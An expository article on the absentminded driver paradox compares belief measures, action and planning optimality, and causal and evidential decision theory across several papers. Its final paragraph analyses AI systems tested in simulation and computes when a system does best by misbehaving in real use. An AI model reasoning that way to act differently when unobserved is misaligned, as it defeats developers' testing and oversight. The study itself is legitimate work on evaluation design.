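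One reply is that the original Beauty has no such dreams, so she has no earlier beliefs about the day to revise. Another is to apply Halpern's rule. Waking does not exclude the path with heads, so that path keeps its probability of 1/2, all of which now falls on Monday. Ackermans finds this counterintuitive but notes that some philosophers accept it.

The driver's case depends on the same point. If he starts from combinations of a path and a time, as Piccione and Rubinstein did, seeing an intersection is new information, and conditioning on it yields their probability of 3/5 that he is at X. But if he considers only complete trips, seeing an intersection rules out nothing, and he has no reason to change his mind about how the trip will end.

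## Does the driver's valuation tell him what to do?

A constant valuation isn't enough to establish Grove and Halpern's claim that the driver has no reason to change his plan. As Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out in their reply, Grove and Halpern compared only the payoffs of a fixed strategy. Even if the plan is worth 4/3 both in the bar and at an intersection, another strategy might look better to the driver when he reaches the intersection.

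To compare strategies, he also has to know what his choice affects. It might determine only what he does at this intersection, or also what he does at the next one. He might even take it as a sign of what he did at an intersection he has already passed.

### Changing one action

Aumann, Hart and Perry let the driver change only his present action. A strategy is action-optimal if no such change would help, given his behaviour at every other visit. They contrasted this with planning optimality, which requires the highest ex ante value. Piccione and Rubinstein had already described the same test, which they called the "modified multiself approach". In their version, the driver thinks of himself at the other intersection as a twin who will follow the plan whatever the driver does now.

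Under the best plan, the driver continues with probability 2/3. If he exits now, he gets 0 at X and 4 at Y. If he continues from Y, he gets 1. If he continues from X, he comes to Y and follows the plan there, which is worth 1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1 = 2. The expected payoffs of exiting and continuing therefore depend on how likely he thinks it is that he is at X.

| Probability of being at X | Exit now | Continue now |
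|---|---|---|
| 3/5 (frequency measure) | 2/5 × 4 = 8/5 | 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5 |
| 2/3 (Z-consistent measure) | 1/3 × 4 = 4/3 | 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 1 = 5/3 |

Under the frequency measure, the two actions are equally good, so the driver may as well follow the coin toss as planned. The Z-consistent measure keeps the value of the trip constant, but under it he would rather continue for certain. He therefore has a reason to depart from his plan, at least when he can change only one action.

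The second row combines Z-consistent beliefs with exit probabilities from the strategy, as Piccione and Rubinstein's formula does. Taking everything from the measure does not help. The average payoff is 1 over the pairs of path and intersection in which the driver exits at the present intersection, and 8/5 over those in which he continues.

### When one choice covers every visit

Suppose instead that the driver assumes that he uses the same p at every intersection, including any he has already passed. He then has to recompute his beliefs for each p he considers, because p affects how likely he is to have reached Y.

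Under the Z-consistent measure, every strategy is worth as much on the road as in the bar, namely 4p − 3p². The best choice is still p = 2/3. Under the frequency measure, which counts the longer paths twice, a strategy is worth

2(4p − 3p²) / (1 + p)

The driver's valuation on the road is highest at about p = 0.53. He would value that strategy at 1.67, compared with 1.6 for the original plan, but it would earn him an average of only 1.28 per trip instead of 1.33. Dividing by 1 + p favours strategies that bring him to fewer intersections.

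Piccione and Rubinstein's test of time consistency, in which the new p applies only from now on and beliefs stay fixed, lies between these two approaches. Under this test, a driver who planned on p = 2/3 would switch to 1/3. But if he had planned on 1/3, he would switch to 1/2, and if he had planned on 1/2, he would switch to 5/12. These revisions converge on p = 4/9, which Piccione and Rubinstein identified as the only time-consistent strategy. It earns about 1.19 per trip, less than tossing a fair coin at each intersection.

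The next table applies all three approaches to both measures. Each cell gives the p that the driver would have no reason to change, with the average payoff per trip in brackets.

| What the driver's choice changes | Frequency measure | Z-consistent measure |
|---|---|---|
| The present action only | 2/3 (1.33) | 0.74 (1.32) |
| Present and later actions, with beliefs held fixed | 4/9 (1.19) | 1/2 (1.25) |
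| The action at every visit, with beliefs recomputed | 0.53 (1.28) | 2/3 (1.33) |

Only two of the six combinations lead to the plan that the driver made in the bar. Tewolde and colleagues study both, and describe each as a way of forming beliefs paired with a theory of choice. The first pairs the frequency measure, or generalized thirding, with causal decision theory, under which the driver judges an action by what it causes. Exiting here does not cause him to exit anywhere else, so he considers the present action alone. The second pairs the Z-consistent measure, or generalized double halving, with evidential decision theory, under which he judges an action by what it would be evidence for. If he chooses a new p here, that is evidence that he chooses the same p whenever he faces the same situation, past or future.

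Grove and Halpern's assumptions can support the original plan, but only with a further assumption about how many visits the driver's choice covers. A driver who uses the Z-consistent measure should stick to the plan if he treats his choice as covering every visit, but not if he treats it as covering only one.

The two pairings disagree about the driver who cannot toss coins. Under causal reasoning, he abandons a plan to continue, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's original argument. He also abandons a plan to exit, because under that plan he must be at X, and continuing once would let him exit at Y for 4. So no deterministic plan is action-optimal. Evidential reasoning avoids this problem. A driver who would exit here would also have exited at X, so exiting is worth 0 and continuing is worth 1, as they were when he planned in the bar.

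This matters because Piccione and Rubinstein thought the example was most paradoxical when the driver has no coin to toss. They disagreed with the suggestion that this version was not particularly interesting, and did not see why a definition of rational choice should require access to a randomizing device.

Evidential reasoning has its own problem. Much of the standard approach to choice under uncertainty rests on the statistician Leonard Savage's theory, in which the possible states of the world do not depend on what a person does. Piccione and Rubinstein pointed out that "being at the second intersection" is not such a state, because it depends on what the driver did at the first. They suggested that one way to avoid the paradox might be to stop maximising expected payoff in cases like this.

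### Can the driver control the next intersection?

Aumann and colleagues thought that only the action-by-action approach was correct. In Piccione and Rubinstein's account of the argument, a driver at one intersection can determine what he does there but not at the other, because he isn't at the other. He knows that he will reason the same way at both intersections. Since he will forget, he can coordinate the two actions only before he sets off.

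Itzhak Gilboa, another contributor to the 1997 debate, went further and replaced the driver with two agents who act independently. Each is equally likely to be the first to face an intersection, and each takes the other's behaviour as given. If both must behave alike, the only equilibrium is the driver's best plan. Without that restriction, there is also an equilibrium in which one agent always exits and the other always continues. Half of the time, the agent who continues comes first and the other then takes the exit for home, so the average payoff is 2. The driver cannot achieve this average with any strategy, which suggests that Gilboa's game differs somewhat from the driver's problem.

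Piccione and Rubinstein accepted that these assumptions were plausible but saw no reason to treat them as the only possible ones. Aumann and colleagues had called control over the later intersection a "mysterious psychic process". Piccione and Rubinstein asked what similar process could convince the driver that a change of mind now gives him no information about what he will do later in identical circumstances.

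They also described a case in which the driver clearly has such control. At each intersection he runs a computer program that works out the rational strategy for him. He then types Y to follow its advice, or N to erase the program and install one that continues with some fixed probability from then on. Suppose the program recommends the best plan and he believes he would have typed Y at any earlier intersection. For some replacement programs, such as one that continues with probability 1/3, typing N now has a higher expected payoff than typing Y.

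The belief that he typed Y before is crucial, however, because the change helps him only if he makes it as an exception. If he types N whenever he has the chance, he does so at X, and the replacement then runs for the whole trip. He continues with probability 1/3 throughout and earns an average of 1 per trip, well below 4/3.

In the policy-minded case, the driver's reasoning at the intersection should take into account that he would have reasoned the same way earlier. Halpern made a similar proposal in a 1997 companion paper. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Halpern assumed that a player reviews his strategy at an information set only the first time he reaches it. The driver then knows during any review that he is at X, and the plan that was best at the start is still best. One possible justification is that a driver who wants to change his plan would have done so at the first opportunity,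 so his wish to change it now shows that he is at X.

Piccione and Rubinstein found this hard to accept. If the driver can infer something from wanting to change the plan, he should also be able to infer something from wanting to keep it. A driver who reviews the plan and keeps it would have kept it at X as well, so he may now be at Y. The result of the review therefore undermines a belief that the review depends on. A driver who knew he was at X would also want to continue now and exit next time, for a payoff of 4. He keeps the original plan only because he must use the same p at both intersections.

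Halpern and Pass later made the chance to reconsider part of the game. The driver gets this chance with a small probability at each intersection, but at most once per trip. He remembers having had it, so he can follow a new strategy from then on. As the probability approaches zero, the best plan made in the bar approaches one in which he continues with probability 2/3 ordinarily and 1/3 after a chance to reconsider. These chances occur at X three times for every two at Y, so Piccione and Rubinstein's probability of 3/5 that he is at X is the right one to use.

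The driver is consistent here because he plans for both situations in advance, but he is no longer playing the original game. If he remembers that he has switched strategies, he knows more than the original information set allows, a point that Halpern and Pass credit to Halpern's 1997 paper. This seems the best explanation of the disagreement over control. The time-consistency test requires a driver who forgets the intersection he has passed but remembers the decision he made there.

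The same problem can arise without absentmindedness, where the choice between the two measures makes no difference. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, which Halpern and Pass call the match-nature game, a player sees whether a fair coin has landed on left or right. He can stop for a payoff of 2, or continue and name the side after forgetting what he saw. If the coin landed on left, his payoff is 3 for a correct answer and -6 for a wrong one. If it landed on right, the payoffs are 4 and -2. The best plan is to stop on left, continue on right and always answer "right", for an average of 3. But when he sees left, he would rather continue and answer "left". That works only if he remembers his change of plan, and if he remembers it, he also knows how the coin landed.

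### Why the best plan passes, and why bad plans can pass too

Piccione and Rubinstein proved that every planning-optimal strategy is also action-optimal if the player can randomize and uses the frequency measure. To see why, suppose the driver raises p slightly at every visit. The change is unlikely to make a difference at both intersections on the same trip, so its total effect is almost exactly the sum of its effects at each one. Each effect counts in proportion to the probability of reaching that intersection, which is also how the frequency measure weights them.

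Tewolde and colleagues give the general formula. The slope of the ex ante value with respect to the probability of an action is the average number of visits multiplied by the expected payoff from taking that action just once. For the driver, raising the probability of continuing lowers the probability of exiting, so this becomes

4 − 6p = (1 + p) × (payoff from continuing now − payoff from exiting now)

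The slope is zero at the best plan, so neither action is better than the other. If the best plan were to take one action with certainty, the slope could be nonzero, but only in the direction of that action.

The converse fails because a slope of zero does not guarantee a maximum. Suppose the disastrous area and the motel are each worth 1 and home is worth 0. Always exiting and always continuing both earn 1, while tossing a fair coin at each intersection earns 3/4, the lowest value of any strategy. The coin still passes the test because the driver is at X with probability 2/3, which makes exiting now and continuing now both worth 2/3. He would have to change his behaviour at both intersections to do better, but the test only allows for a change at one.

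*On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* (Lambert, Marple and Shoham, 2018) extends action optimality to games with several players, and one of its examples has a similar structure. A policeman waits for an absentminded driver either at the first exit or at the end of the highway, and a camera catches her if she takes the second exit. She gets 1 if she escapes and 0 if not, while he loses 1 if she escapes. There is no ordinary equilibrium in behavioural strategies, because randomizing is always worse for her than either always exiting or never exiting, and he can catch her if he expects either one.

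If each player considers only the present action, an equilibrium does exist, in which she continues with probability 0.62 and he waits at the first exit with probability 0.45. She escapes 38% of the time, but would escape 55% of the time if she always took the first exit. Lambert and colleagues prove that every finite game has an equilibrium in their sense, but this one exists only because she does not consider changing her whole strategy. They defend the restriction by arguing that control over future actions often makes little sense for players with imperfect recall, though they accept that some situations call for more control.

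With a single information set, evidential reasoning does better than causal reasoning because it compares whole strategies by their ex ante value and so accepts only the best ones. With several information sets, it can also accept a suboptimal strategy. Suppose that a player chooses left or right, forgets the choice and then chooses again at a separate information set. Choosing right twice pays 2, choosing left twice pays 1 and choosing one of each pays nothing. Choosing left twice passes both the causal and evidential tests, because changing the action at just one information set lowers the payoff. As Tewolde and colleagues summarize, every planning-optimal strategy passes the evidential test with the Z-consistent measure, and every strategy that passes that test also passes the causal test with the frequency measure. Neither statement holds in reverse.

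### Later uses

In their theory of equilibrium, Halpern and Pass avoid the question of what the driver should do if he reconsiders. Players choose a strategy before the game, commit to it and remember it. The players' beliefs are about whether they reach a point in the game, not whether they are there now. The driver is certain to reach X, so comparing strategies at the information set is the same as comparing them in the bar, and p = 2/3 remains the best choice.

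*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (Wittbrodt, 2026) applies action optimality to a negotiation with a deadline. In each round, one side proposes one of two deals, and the other side accepts or rejects it. The sides prefer different deals, but both prefer either to no deal. If both sides can keep track of the rounds, the proposer gets her favourite deal immediately, because the other side would accept it in the last round. A respondent who cannot tell which round it is may reject that deal even in the last round, so the proposer may concede.

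If both sides are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which the proposer insists on her favourite deal until the last round and then sometimes gives way. The respondent accepts her favourite with a probability equal to her payoff from the other deal divided by her payoff from her favourite. If the other deal is worth 1 to her and her favourite is worth 3, he accepts one time in three. Wittbrodt proves that in this game, unlike in games generally, the action-by-action test and planning in advance give the same equilibria. The respondent could therefore be a committee with a fixed mandate that doesn't mention how many rounds remain, rather than someone forgetful.

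Action optimality is also easier to compute than planning optimality. Finding the best plan means finding the highest point of a polynomial, which is very hard in large games, whereas a computer can look for an action-optimal strategy by repeatedly moving uphill. Tewolde and colleagues compared algorithms on 61 test problems in 2026. A commercial program that looks for the best plan finished on 28% of them. Several uphill methods finished on more than 80%, and in the main results they matched the best plan's value wherever it was known. But the researchers also constructed a problem where all of these methods can end up with a strategy arbitrarily worse than the best one.

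Some of their test problems concern AI systems that developers test in simulation before using them. This works only if the system cannot tell a test from real use and does not remember earlier tests, so the system is in a position like the driver's. In one example, a system gets 10 for behaving badly in real use, 1 for behaving well in real use, and nothing if it behaves badly in a test. The developer runs up to two tests, each with probability 4/5. The system's best plan is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns 2.43 on average. Always behaving badly earns only 2, but it is action-optimal, because behaving well just once would lower the payoff to 1.8.
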